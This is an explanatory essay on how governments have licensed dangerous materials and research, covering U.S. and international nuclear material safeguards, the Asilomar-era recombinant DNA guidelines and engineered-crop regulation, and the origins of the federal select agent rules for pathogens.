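Most radioactive material is restricted by default. Under *§ 30.3 Activities requiring license* of the federal regulations (eCFR), nobody may make, transfer, own or use "byproduct material" without a specific or general license or an exemption. Byproduct material is mostly material made radioactive in reactors. The requirements increase with the quantity of material.

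The eCFR's *§ 30.71 Schedule B* lists how much of each radioactive material anyone may hold without a license. For cesium-137, which factories use in gauges, the limit is 10 microcuries. A microcurie is a measure of radioactivity equal to 37,000 atomic decays a second. The limits vary with the hazard, from 1,000 microcuries for tritium down to 0.1 for polonium-210. The eCFR's *§ 30.18 Exempt quantities* forbids people to combine exempt amounts into a stronger source.

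A factory that wants a larger cesium source for a gauge can usually rely on a general license. The NRC reviews the device's design before the distributor may sell it, so the factory does not have to show that its staff have any training in radiation. If the gauge contains 10 millicuries or more, a thousand times the exempt quantity, the factory must also register it. A hospital machine that irradiates blood may contain more than a thousand curies, and the hospital needs a specific license.

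One weakness of general licenses is that people can hold one without knowing it. When the NRC sampled its general licensees between 1984 and 1986, many were unaware of the rules. Some had thrown away their gauges as scrap, and steel mills had melted the gauges and contaminated the steel. The NRC later added a registration fee and a formal process for the stronger devices, but its *Requirements for Certain Generally Licensed Industrial Devices Containing Byproduct Material* left out most users, such as the owners of exit signs. By 2012, about 1,200 general licensees had registered and the agency was tracking some 45,000 more, according to its *General License Registration and Tracking*.

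Smoke detectors are among the more lightly regulated uses of nuclear material, since the maker needs a license but the owner does not. The owner's exemption applies to the detector as a product, not to the quantity of americium-241 inside it. Americium-241 is not in the schedule of exempt quantities, so a person who bought the same amount by itself would need a license. Under the eCFR's *§ 30.20 Gas and aerosol detectors containing byproduct material*, the owner's exemption depends on the maker's or distributor's license, and an applicant for that license must describe the detector's design, prototype tests and quality control.

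The Atomic Energy Commission licensed the first distributor of smoke detectors containing radioactive material in 1963, when buyers were mainly factories and public buildings, and exempted homeowners from licensing in 1969. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Smoke Detectors* gives the doses that justify the exemption. Two detectors in a home expose a resident to less than 0.002 millirem a year, which someone on the East Coast receives from natural sources in about 12 hours. Swallowing the radioactive source from a detector would give a dose of 600 millirem.

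Plutonium, enriched uranium and uranium-233 fall under separate rules as "special nuclear material." Uranium-233, which reactors make from thorium, can also be used in weapons. The eCFR's *§ 74.2 Scope* requires record-keeping starting at one gram. Many states have agreements with the NRC to license small amounts themselves. The eCFR's *§ 150.11 Critical mass* sets their limit at 350 grams of uranium-235, 200 grams of uranium-233 or 200 grams of plutonium. For a mixture, the holder adds up the fractions of each limit, and the total cannot exceed one. A laboratory with 175 grams of uranium-235 and 100 grams of plutonium has half of each limit, so it is exactly at the maximum.

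Above these amounts, the main concern is theft, and NRC's *Safeguard Categories of SNM* sorts licensees into three security categories.

| Material | Category III | Category II | Category I |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or uranium-233 | More than 15 g | More than 500 g | 2 kg or more |
| U-235 in uranium enriched to 20% or more | More than 15 g | More than 1 kg | 5 kg or more |
| U-235 in uranium enriched to 10–20% | More than 1 kg | 10 kg or more | Never |
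| U-235 in uranium enriched to less than 10% | 10 kg or more | Never | Never |

A power station may therefore hold several tonnes of U-235 in its fuel and stay in Category III, because a thief would still need an enrichment plant. A Category I site must have armed guards able to defeat an assault. Only two privately run plants in the country are Category I sites, and both make fuel for the Navy.

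A licensee might hold several materials, each in an amount below its own threshold. The NRC handles this with a "formula quantity," which counts plutonium and uranium-233 at two and a half times their weight:

grams = U-235 + 2.5 × (uranium-233 + plutonium).

U-235 counts toward the total only if the uranium is enriched to 20 percent or more. A total of 5,000 or more puts the site in Category I. For example, a laboratory might hold 3,000 grams of U-235 in highly enriched uranium and 900 grams of plutonium. Either material alone would belong in Category II, but together they come to 3,000 + 2.5 × 900 = 5,250, so the laboratory must meet the Category I rules. If it shipped out 101 grams of plutonium, the total would fall to 4,997.5 and the laboratory would move to Category II, though the danger would hardly have changed. Any threshold has this defect, but adjusting a guard force gram by gram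 would be too expensive.

### International safeguards

After the Baruch Plan failed, international control took the form of national ownership with inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, recognized five nuclear-weapon states. All other members had to give up nuclear weapons and put all their nuclear material under IAEA safeguards.

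Safeguards work much like a bank audit. A plant reports what it held at the start of a period, what came in, what went out and what it holds at the end. Inspectors check the figures with their own measurements and calculate the difference:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

If a plant starts with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 50 and ships 45, it should have 105. If inspectors find 104, one kilogram is unaccounted for. It may be stuck in the pipes, the scales may be wrong, or somebody may have taken it.

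The IAEA judges such gaps against a "significant quantity," roughly the amount from which a country might be able to make one bomb, allowing for manufacturing losses. This is 8 kilograms for plutonium and 25 kilograms for U-235 in highly enriched uranium. *The categorisation of nuclear material in the context of integrated safeguards*, from Australia's foreign ministry (DFAT), describes a further division into direct-use material, which can go into a weapon without further enrichment or time in a reactor, and indirect-use material, which can't. The agency aims to detect the loss of a significant quantity within about a month for separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, three months for plutonium still in spent fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium. These times roughly follow how long a country would need to turn each material into a weapon.

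Accounting becomes less reliable as plants get bigger. A large reprocessing plant may separate 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, so a measurement error of 1 percent is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. In 2003 Japan reported that it could not account for 206 kilograms of plutonium that its much smaller Tokai plant should have separated since 1977. It later attributed most of the gap to plutonium lost in liquid waste and to radioactive decay. Inspectors at such plants therefore also use cameras, seals and frequent visits. Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, argued in 1995 that the significant quantities were too high, since a skilled designer would need less.

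A more serious gap was that audits covered only what a country declared. Iraq had joined the treaty, and inspectors regularly checked its declared fuel at the Tuwaitha research center near Baghdad. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors with much wider powers found a large secret program to enrich uranium, part of it in buildings at Tuwaitha that earlier inspectors had no right to enter. The consultants of 1946 had worried about plants of unfamiliar design, but Iraq had revived a magnetic method that the United States had used at Oak Ridge and then abandoned as wasteful. Experts thought the method obsolete, and few Western analysts had looked for it.

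The IAEA's members responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that most treaty members have since adopted. A country that adopts it must report on its whole nuclear industry, including uranium mining and the manufacture of enrichment equipment, and must admit inspectors to undeclared sites at short notice. Before the protocol, inspectors had already begun to swipe surfaces for microscopic particles, which can reveal past nuclear work. In North Korea, samples taken in 1992 contradicted the government's account of how much plutonium it had separated. The government refused further access, left the treaty in 2003 and tested a weapon in 2006. Inspectors had warned of the problem for years, but the IAEA could not make anyone act.

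### How far nuclear weapons spread

In 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 might have them by the 1970s. Vermeer counts only ten countries that have ever acquired them, although dozens could have. One of the ten, South Africa, dismantled its arsenal. Mark and Scher (2025) write in *Governing AI R&D* that there are no widely publicized reports of a terrorist group or other private body having a nuclear weapon.

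Controls on material only partly explain why more countries haven't built nuclear weapons. Japan has enrichment and reprocessing plants and could build a weapon, but its restraint owes more to public opinion and American military protection. The case for controls is stronger where a country wanted the plants and could not get them. In 1976, American pressure led South Korea, which had begun secret weapons research, to give up a plan to buy a French reprocessing plant. Nuclear transfers are hard to hide, as Klyman and Piliero say, so Washington had time to object to the sale.

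India's nuclear test of May 1974 exposed a different weakness, the reliance on a government's word that the 1946 consultants had rejected. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied, with heavy water from the United States, in return for a promise of peaceful use. The reactor was publicly known, but no international inspectors checked it, and India called the test a peaceful explosion. The main exporting countries then formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to agree on common conditions for sales, and in 1978 Congress required most customers for American reactors and fuel to accept safeguards on all their nuclear plants. Vermeer finds that Atoms for Peace probably accelerated the spread of weapons, but that it also helped create many of the institutions that later slowed that spread.

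A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, did more damage by weakening the choke point. In the 1970s he worked for a Dutch contractor to a European enrichment company and took home designs for centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium with far less space and power than the old Oak Ridge plant. Pakistan used the designs to make weapon material. Khan's network then sold centrifuge equipment to Iran, Libya and North Korea, partly through a factory in Malaysia. In 2003 Western governments stopped a ship carrying parts to Libya, and Khan confessed the next year. The 1946 consultants had noted that no physical law required enrichment plants to stay huge. As the plants shrank, governments also had to control ordinary-looking machine parts that many factories can make.

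Licenses for less dangerous material have failed in a simpler way. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, set up sham firms to test the system in 2007 and 2016. In each test it obtained a genuine license for industrial radioactive sources, which could contaminate an area but not explode. The NRC tightened its checks on new applicants after the first test, and some of the later attempts failed. The review for a specific license is supposed to establish who the applicant is, but in these cases the reviewers had learned little beyond what the applicant told them.

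### What licensing cost nuclear power

Reactor licenses serve mainly to prevent accidents, and the industry has long blamed them for its high costs. Until 1989 a company needed one permit to build a plant and another to run it, so it could spend billions before learning whether it could sell any power. The owner of the Shoreham plant on Long Island finished it in 1984 at a cost of about $5.5 billion. Local officials refused to take part in an evacuation plan, and the company received its full-power license only in 1989, after it had agreed with New York State to close the plant.

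New reactor designs are expensive to license, even before they are built. NuScale, an American company, says it spent more than $500 million to win approval for a small reactor. Its first customers cancelled their order in 2023 because the expected price of the power had risen too far. Research suggests that regulation is only part of the problem. Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues found in 2020 that the cost of containment buildings, which enclose reactors, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and that safety rules explained only part of the increase.

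Delaying a reactor causes deaths as well as raising costs if coal plants supply the missing power. Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution since 1971. They assumed that fossil fuels would otherwise have supplied all of that power, which is too simple, but even a quarter of their estimate would far exceed the deaths from reactor accidents.

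American policy has recently turned sharply toward faster approval. An executive order of May 2025 directed the NRC to revise its rules wholesale. The aim is to approve new reactors within 18 months and to quadruple nuclear capacity by 2050, according to Murphy (2026), in *US nuclear regulator’s overhaul of rules to run well into 2027*. Fletcher (2026), in *How The U.S. Is Removing Regulatory Hurdles To Increase Nuclear Power*, reports that past reviews took up to five years and that the NRC has approved construction of the country's first small modular reactor, a 300-megawatt unit at Oak Ridge.

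Several changes became final in the fall of 2026. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) reports that applicants may now rely on tests from reactors that the Energy or War Departments have already authorized, provided they identify any differences in design, site or hazards. Contested hearings, which often took years, should finish in about one, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026). They will run alongside the technical review instead of after it. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) reports that, under another rule, the commission's independent expert committee will concentrate on new designs and serious safety issues.

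Most of this fits Biber and Ruhl's argument that individual review is worthwhile only where cases differ. The tenth reactor of a proven design needs less study than the first. The change to the expert committee is riskier, because a flaw in a familiar design would be present in every copy. The NRC has also proposed narrower environmental reviews and a change to its radiation protection rule. The rule change could alter the safety standard itself. Finan (2026) argues in *Nuclear Regulatory Reform Beyond the Permitting Bill* that the reforms will last only if they preserve safety oversight and public confidence.

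Faster approval may save less time than its supporters hope. The owners of the Vogtle plant in Georgia applied for a license for two new reactors in March 2008, received it in February 2012 and began operating the first one commercially in July 2023. An 18-month review would have saved them about two and a half years out of fifteen. Most of the delay came during construction, although safety rules slowed some of that work.

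None of the three final rules loosens control over weapons material. A government can license power stations faster and still guard plutonium as closely as before, because a license for a power station and a license for plutonium address different dangers.

### Control of knowledge

Scientists began the secrecy about nuclear research themselves. Mark and Scher describe how physicists led by Leo Szilard withheld papers around 1940, including one showing that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists measured graphite wrongly, rejected it and turned to heavy water, but they could never obtain enough of it. The secret may have mattered a good deal, but only for the few years when a small group held it and their rivals were mistaken about graphite.

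The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made secrecy permanent through a category called "restricted data." It covers information about the design of atomic weapons, the production of their materials and the use of those materials for power, unless the government has declassified it. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because it is secret without any official decision to classify it. In principle, a physicist who works out a weapon design at home is not allowed to publish it.

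Even in 1946, the US government's own advisers put a modest value on nuclear secrecy. Acheson's committee estimated that the information the United States would have to reveal to negotiate the plan for international control of atomic energy might save as much as a year for a country with the industry and uranium to build a bomb in five years. In the 1960s, the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no access to secrets to design a bomb from public sources, and within about three years they had a credible design. They could not have built it without plutonium. Iraq also drew on declassified American documents for its magnetic enrichment method, but spent years and a great deal of money on the plants.

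A court considered the limits of restricted data in 1979. The journalist Howard Morland had written an article for *The Progressive*, a Wisconsin magazine, explaining the principle of the hydrogen bomb, which he had worked out from unclassified publications and interviews. The government sued to stop publication, and Judge Robert Warren granted an injunction in March. American courts presume that such an order, known as a prior restraint, is unconstitutional. Mark and Scher explain that courts allow it only against a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety.

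Warren doubted that the article would let anyone build a bomb at home, but he thought it might help a country that already had the necessary industry. He reasoned that wrongly stopping the article would damage free speech, but wrongly allowing it "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all." This reasoning gives almost any restriction a strong case if the imagined harm is large enough, and it leaves out how much the article would have raised the probability of that harm. A hydrogen bomb needs an ordinary atomic bomb to set it off, so a reader would still have needed plutonium or enriched uranium.

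The injunction lasted about six months. In September a newspaper in Madison printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, that contained much of the same information, and the government dropped the case. *The Progressive* published the article in November. Because the case ended before an appeals court decided it, the constitutional question was still open when the government later required licenses to publish encryption code.

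## Recombinant DNA research and engineered crops

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists make by joining pieces from different organisms. They usually put it into a bacterium, which copies it as it multiplies and may make the protein that the added gene encodes.

Biologists stopped some recombinant DNA experiments in 1974 even though nobody knew whether the technique was dangerous, whereas plutonium was a known danger when Congress restricted it. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, set strict rules for the scientists it paid. It relaxed most of them between 1978 and 1982, as evidence accumulated that the common experiments were safe.

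### The pause of 1974

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was planning to join DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumors in hamsters, to DNA from a virus that infects bacteria. His group considered putting the hybrid into *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) describes how the microbiologist Robert Pollack telephoned Berg to object, and Berg postponed the *E. coli* step. There was already some reassuring evidence, since SV40 had contaminated early polio vaccine and the available records of several million recipients showed no change in cancer rates.

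The enzyme EcoRI, which a San Francisco laboratory isolated in 1972, soon made such experiments much easier. It cuts DNA so that the ends stick to any other DNA cut the same way. At a conference in June 1973, biologists heard what it could do, and one exclaimed, "Now we can combine any DNA." They voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards, and the academy put Berg in charge.

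In July 1974, Berg's committee published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), asking scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance. The other would link DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria or other cells. The committee acknowledged that its concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk." It also asked the NIH to run experiments on the hazards and write guidelines.

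The request had no legal force, yet the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* records that scientists universally observed the pause. Complying was fairly easy because the pause did not affect most biology research, and the committee had promised a conference early the next year to reconsider it. In France, the state research agency also enforced the pause when reviewing grants.

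### The Asilomar conference

About 150 people, nearly all of them molecular biologists, met from February 24 to 27, 1975, at Asilomar, a conference center on the California coast. *Money and murder* (Cobb, 2025) describes them as excited by the prospect of new drugs and terrified of creating a disease by accident. They knew too little to calculate the risk, and Fredrickson points out that to learn more they would have to run the same experiments that looked hazardous.

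Sydney Brenner, a biologist from Cambridge, England, led a session on making bacteria and viruses that could not survive outside a laboratory, so that a leak or a careless worker would matter less. Several specialists stayed up that night and designed a safer virus on paper.

The following evening, a panel of lawyers explained negligence and liability, and one suggested that the secretary of labor might end up controlling the research. Alexander Capron, another lawyer on the panel, told Michigan Public (2025) that they had warned the scientists to take the lead, because otherwise less informed people would step in. According to Fredrickson, this made the scientists more determined to reach an agreement.

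On the last morning of the Asilomar conference, participants approved a statement with four or five votes against. One opponent, James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, had signed the 1974 letter but now wanted to resume work without such detailed restrictions. Another, Joshua Lederberg, had worried that the recommendations would become law. The published version, *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975), matched four levels of containment to four levels of estimated risk. It advised that "the standards of protection should be greater at the beginning" and should change as knowledge improved.

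### The NIH Guidelines

The NIH issued rules in June 1976. They were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations, according to the NIH's *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research*. Singer (1977) explains in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* how the rules combined two kinds of barrier.

Physical containment had four levels. P1 required ordinary good practice in a microbiology laboratory. P2 added limits on access and precautions against airborne droplets, and P3 required safety cabinets and low air pressure, so that air flowed into the room. P4 required an isolated facility of the kind built for the deadliest microbes, with air locks, showers and treatment of everything that left.

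Biological containment had three levels. EK1 required the use of K-12, a laboratory strain of *E. coli* that does not usually settle in the human gut. EK2 required scientists to weaken the bacterium, or the DNA carrying the new gene, until the gene survived outside the laboratory in no more than one cell in 100 million. EK3 required an EK2 system that had also passed tests in animals.

The protection from a weakened strain depends on how many cells escape:

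expected survivors = cells released × fraction that survive.

If someone spills 1,000 EK2 bacteria, each with a 10⁻⁸ chance of surviving, the expected number of survivors is 0.00001. Ten liters of dense culture can hold about 10¹³ bacteria, so spilling that much could leave 100,000 survivors. A strain that is safe on a laboratory bench may therefore be less safe in a factory.

The level required depended on where the DNA came from. The table gives the rules for "shotgun" experiments, in which a scientist breaks up all of an organism's DNA and inserts the fragments without knowing what each one does.

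| Source of the DNA put into K-12 | Required containment |
|---|---|
| Harmless bacteria that already exchange genes with *E. coli* | P1 and EK1 |
| Most plants | P2 and EK1 |
| Birds | P3 and EK2 |
| Humans and other primates | P4 and EK2, or P3 and EK3 |

Primate DNA ranked highest because it was the most likely to carry viruses or genes that could affect people. A scientist who had purified a single harmless gene could drop one level on either scale.

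The guidelines banned some experiments even in a P4 laboratory. Scientists could not use DNA from the more dangerous pathogens, clone genes for potent toxins such as botulinum, or make plant diseases more virulent. They could not give microbes a drug resistance that the microbes do not acquire naturally if this might undermine treatment. The guidelines also prohibited releasing any recombinant organism into the environment. Cultures above 10 liters that contained DNA known to make a harmful product were prohibited unless the NIH's advisory committee made an exception.

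These rules delayed useful work. By January 1977 nobody had submitted an EK3 system for approval, so shotgun work with human DNA required one of the few P4 laboratories. In September 1978 a Harvard team trying to clone the human insulin gene flew to a P4 laboratory at Porton Down, a British government site. The attempt failed because rat DNA had contaminated the samples. That same month the California company Genentech and its academic partners announced that they had made human insulin in bacteria. They had built the gene from chemicals, and the rules required less containment for a synthetic gene because it could not carry an unknown virus. The guidelines thus put cloning the natural gene at a disadvantage but did not block the synthetic route.

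### Grants as licenses

An NIH grant worked much like a specific license. The applicant had to estimate the hazard, describe the containment and certify that the laboratory was suitable. The university had to set up a committee that could inspect the facilities. The NIH's scientific reviewers then considered the safety plan along with the merit of the research. By January 1977 the National Science Foundation, NASA, the Defense Department and the federal energy research agency had agreed to apply the guidelines to their own grantees.

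Federal funding gave the government a means of control that the materials did not. *E. coli* was everywhere, and laboratories freely shared the enzymes, but few academic biologists could work without federal money. They also had reason to take the threat of losing it seriously. In 1980 Martin Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles, used recombinant DNA on two patients in Israel and Italy without his university's approval, and he lost federal grants as a result.

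The NIH could not punish a company for breaking its guidelines if the company paid for its own research, because there was no grant to withdraw. Johnson (1982), in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, reports that most companies still chose to comply. They probably wanted to avoid lawsuits and new laws. The NIH's inability to enforce the guidelines mattered more as companies approached production, because they would want to grow bacteria in much larger volumes than university researchers did.

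### Cambridge and Congress

Cambridge, Massachusetts, regulated the research before the federal government had decided who should control it. In 1976 Harvard planned a P3 laboratory there, and Mayor Alfred Vellucci asked the city council to stop it. "Something could crawl out of the laboratory, such as a Frankenstein," he said, according to Time's *Doomsday*. Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology agreed to suspend P3 work while an eight-member citizens' board studied the matter. In February 1977 the council overruled Vellucci and let the research resume under an ordinance only slightly stricter than the NIH rules.

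The next month, a committee of federal agencies concluded that Congress should pass a law covering everyone. Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain* describes a bill sponsored by Senator Edward Kennedy under which a federal commission would have licensed and inspected laboratories and fined violators up to $10,000 a day. Other bills ranged from a complete halt while the risks were studied to certification of researchers. Kennedy's bill, S. 1217, and a House bill, H.R. 11192, got through their committees, but neither reached a floor vote.

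One obstacle was that supporters of regulation disagreed about whether federal law should override local rules in cities like Cambridge. Universities wanted a single national standard. The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA* reports that Harvard withdrew its support when an amendment weakened the override in the House bill, and that a senior congressman then asked a Harvard lobbyist to draft a replacement. The bill that left committee restored a strong override, but Kennedy's bill did not have one.

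Meanwhile scientists lobbied against the bills, and the evidence increasingly supported their case. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist in Alabama, had answered the 1974 letter with a 16-page memorandum that proposed tighter limits. He then led the work on χ1776, one of the first certified EK2 strains. In April 1977 he wrote to NIH director Fredrickson that he no longer considered K-12 experiments dangerous. By 1980 the main proposal in Congress, S. 2234, would only have required companies and others not covered by the NIH rules to notify the government of their work. Congress did not act on that bill either.

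### Testing the danger

The main question about K-12 was whether an ordinary laboratory accident could start an epidemic. A bacterium would have to escape, survive in a person, spread to others and make them ill. At Asilomar, two British scientists had presented evidence that K-12 was unlikely to pass its added genes to other gut bacteria. In 1977, infectious disease experts met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and dismissed the idea that a scientist might accidentally turn K-12 into a dangerous gut pathogen.

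The fear remained that bacteria might deliver a cancer virus. Wallace Rowe, Malcolm Martin and their colleagues at the NIH tested this possibility with polyoma, a virus that causes tumors in newborn mice and other small laboratory mammals but does not appear to infect people. Polyoma infects mice so easily that even a little working virus released by the bacteria should have caused a detectable infection. The guidelines required P4, or maximum, containment, so the team used a laboratory of that kind at Fort Detrick, Maryland.

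The researchers put the complete DNA of the virus into K-12 and gave the living bacteria to mice by mouth or by injection. No mouse became infected. When they cut the viral DNA back out of its carrier and injected it directly, it caused infection, so the bacteria had copied the DNA correctly without transferring it to the mice.

They also put the DNA into a virus that infects bacteria. A single copy was harmless because the carrier's DNA interrupted it. Two copies joined end to end could infect mice when injected, since a mouse cell could recover an intact copy from the pair, but far less efficiently than polyoma itself. The team published the results in March 1979 and considered them reassuring. Two critics, Barbara Rosenberg and Lee Simon, replied in *Nature* that year that the experiments had not settled the matter, partly because some of the hybrids had proved infectious. The critics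 were right that tests of one virus could not show that every experiment was safe. But the results were strong evidence against the fear behind the strictest rules, that ordinary K-12 carrying viral DNA would infect anyone who swallowed it.

The NIH had begun to loosen the rules before these results appeared. According to Johnson, a December 1978 revision reduced restrictions the agency now considered unnecessary and created a procedure for further changes. In January 1980 the NIH lowered containment for many experiments with K-12, which about 80 percent of studies used, and let many scientists report only to their local committee. It lowered containment for other work that November, and in July 1981 it exempted K-12 research from the guidelines.

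Allan Campbell and David Baltimore, an Asilomar organizer, wanted to go further and make the guidelines voluntary. But in February 1982 the NIH's advisory committee voted 17 to 3 to keep them mandatory for institutions with NIH funding, with prior review for certain experiments. The committee thus removed controls from the work it understood best while keeping them on work it was less sure about.

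Berg's committee asked for a program of risk experiments in 1974, but the NIH did not propose a formal plan for one until April 1979, after the first relaxation of the rules. Much of the early loosening therefore relied on expert judgment about K-12. Later experience supported that judgment. Berg (1995) reported that scientists had done millions of experiments over twenty years with no documented harm to public health. Many of these took place after the rules had been relaxed, so strict containment cannot explain the whole record.

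The rules were also easier to loosen because they were agency guidelines rather than a statute. The NIH could change them by publishing a proposal at least 30 days before its advisory committee met, hearing comments in public and having the director decide. If Congress had written the containment levels into law, each change might have needed another act of Congress.

### Judging the product or the method

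The 1976 guidelines kept recombinant organisms indoors, but engineered crops have to grow in fields. Weakening the organism to contain it is also of little use for crops, because farmers want plants that thrive. The United States and Europe dealt with this problem differently.

Under the American Coordinated Framework of 1986, officials assessed the characteristics and intended use of a crop or microbe, and did not consider it dangerous merely because it was made with recombinant DNA. European law from 1990 applied special rules to organisms because they were genetically modified, and anyone who wanted to release one needed prior authorization.

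Suppose two breeders produce wheat with the same gene for resistance to a fungus, one by crossing wheat with a wild relative and the other by inserting the gene in a laboratory. If the plants are otherwise alike, they pose the same danger in the field. A regulator who judges products should therefore treat them alike, while one who judges methods reviews only the engineered wheat.

Judging the method makes more sense when it is new, because nobody yet knows which products to worry about, and scientists can tell before starting work whether it will involve recombinant DNA. The NIH began this way too, but it graded experiments by their likely hazard and exempted whole groups as it learned more. Crops also warrant some caution that laboratory bacteria do not, because seeds and pollen spread and may be impossible to recall. Berg found no harm to public health, but that does not show that every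 engineered crop is harmless to wild plants or neighboring farms.

The case for regulating crops by breeding method weakens as experience accumulates. Officials spend time on safe plants because of how breeders made them, while a risky plant made by an older method may escape special review. Individual review is worthwhile mainly where cases differ in risk, as Biber and Ruhl argued, and the method alone is a poor guide to risk. Newer tools also make a method-based rule harder to enforce. Gene editing, such as the CRISPR-Cas9 technique that Vermeer describes, can make a small change that might also have arisen naturally. An inspector who finds such a change may be unable to tell how it got there and would have to rely on the breeder's records.

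Judging products also has practical problems. Five American agencies shared the work through a coordinating committee set up in 1986, but by 1990 one of them, the Environmental Protection Agency, was refusing to attend until the others agreed to reform the committee. European countries, by contrast, were preparing matching national laws under two common directives, one on work in contained facilities and one on deliberate release. A developer in Europe could at least be sure that an engineered crop needed authorization, however little it differed from an ordinary one.

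### What Asilomar left out

Critics have long objected that the scientists at Asilomar were regulating themselves. Berg chose the final list of guests, and few of them had handled dangerous microbes. When questioned by a participant, the group that wrote a report on bacterial hazards admitted that it had too little experience with organisms that cause epidemics. Some participants also had money at stake. Stanford had applied for a patent on the basic method in November 1974, and both inventors, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, attended.

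The group Science for the People told the conference in an open letter that biologists could not regulate the field wisely alone. The participants never formally discussed the letter. Sheldon Krimsky, who served on the Cambridge citizens' board, later argued that the organizers should have sought out environmental groups and experts on workers' health. He conceded that a wider meeting might have lost control of the issues.

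The charge of self-interest is weakest on accidents. Scientists who wanted only to protect their work had reason to write lax rules, yet these rules proved stricter than necessary. The citizens of Cambridge, who had no research to protect, studied the same question for months and reached nearly the same standard. In December 1978, the NIH also added 14 members to its advisory committee, including six who were not biologists.

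The critics have a stronger case on ethics. The historian Charles Weiner, quoted by the campaign group GMWatch, observed that the organizers excluded human genetic intervention and possible abuses of the research. Scientists could agree on how to keep bacteria in a laboratory without agreeing on whether anyone should alter human embryos, and the question of embryos returned decades later. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the birth of babies whose genomes he had edited, despite national rules and other scientists' calls for a moratorium. Vermeer notes that some researchers knew of the work and did not stop it.

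The most serious omission at Asilomar was deliberate misuse. The organizers ruled out discussion of biological weapons because the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 already covered them, according to South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025). The Soviet Union had signed that treaty and sent scientists to the conference, but it was also planning secret weapons work with recombinant DNA. In June 1982 the NIH's advisory committee considered adding a ban on such weapons to the guidelines and declined, again because the treaty already prohibited them. But the treaty did not provide for inspectors, and the NIH's power to withhold grants had no effect on people who did not want them.

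## Dangerous pathogens and synthetic DNA

American rules on dangerous pathogens became stricter over time, whereas the rules on recombinant DNA became looser. Until 1997, laboratories in the United States could send each other plague or anthrax bacteria without telling the federal government. By 2003, a laboratory had to register before it could keep them, and the FBI had to check everyone who handled them.

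Congress tightened the law after two crimes, and it now requires a license for named organisms. Licensing by organism made sense when people could get a virus only from nature or from someone who already had it. Companies can now make DNA to order, so governments are adding controls on its sale.

### From mail order to a federal list

In May 1995, Larry Wayne Harris ordered three vials of freeze-dried plague bacteria from the American Type Culture Collection, a large supplier of microbes in Maryland. Harris, who lived in Ohio, had trained in microbiology and had links to Aryan Nations, a white supremacist group. Morse (2015) recounts in *Pathogen Security-Help or Hindrance?* that the supplier sold only to established laboratories, so Harris sent false details on a fake letterhead. He then called to complain about slow delivery. A suspicious telephone operator raised the alarm, according to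 the Los Angeles Times' *Man Arrested in Probe of Illegal Shipment of Plague Bacteria*. Police found the vials unopened in the glove compartment of his car.

No law had forbidden the purchase. The National Select Agent Registry's *About Us* confirms that laboratories could transfer pathogens within the country without a license and without reporting the transfer. Prosecutors could charge Harris only over how he had obtained the vials. He pleaded guilty to one count of wire fraud and received 18 months' probation, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Supremacist Pleads Guilty In Plague Case*.

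A federal review then found rules limiting who could possess dangerous plant and animal pathogens, but no similar rules for human ones. In the Antiterrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act of 1996, Congress told the health department to list the agents that most threatened the public. The department had to weigh how ill an agent makes people, how easily it spreads, and whether vaccines or treatments exist. From April 1997, anyone who sent or received one of the 42 listed microbes and toxins had to register with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). But a laboratory that already had anthrax bacteria and never shipped them did not have to register.

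This gap mattered in the fall of 2001, when someone mailed anthrax spores to news organizations and two senators. The letters made 22 people ill and killed five, and decontaminating offices cost more than $23 million, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Bioterrorism*. When the FBI asked the CDC which laboratories held the Ames strain, the type of anthrax in the letters, the CDC could name only those that had transferred it since 1997.

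Congress extended the controls from transfers to possession in two steps. The USA PATRIOT Act of October 2001 barred certain people, including fugitives, users of illegal drugs and anyone convicted of a serious crime, from possessing listed agents. It also criminalized possessing any biological agent without a peaceful purpose. In June 2002 the Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act required laboratories to register possession as well as transfers, and required background checks on everyone with access. It also authorized inspections and extended the controls to pathogens of livestock and crops.

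### How the Select Agent Program works

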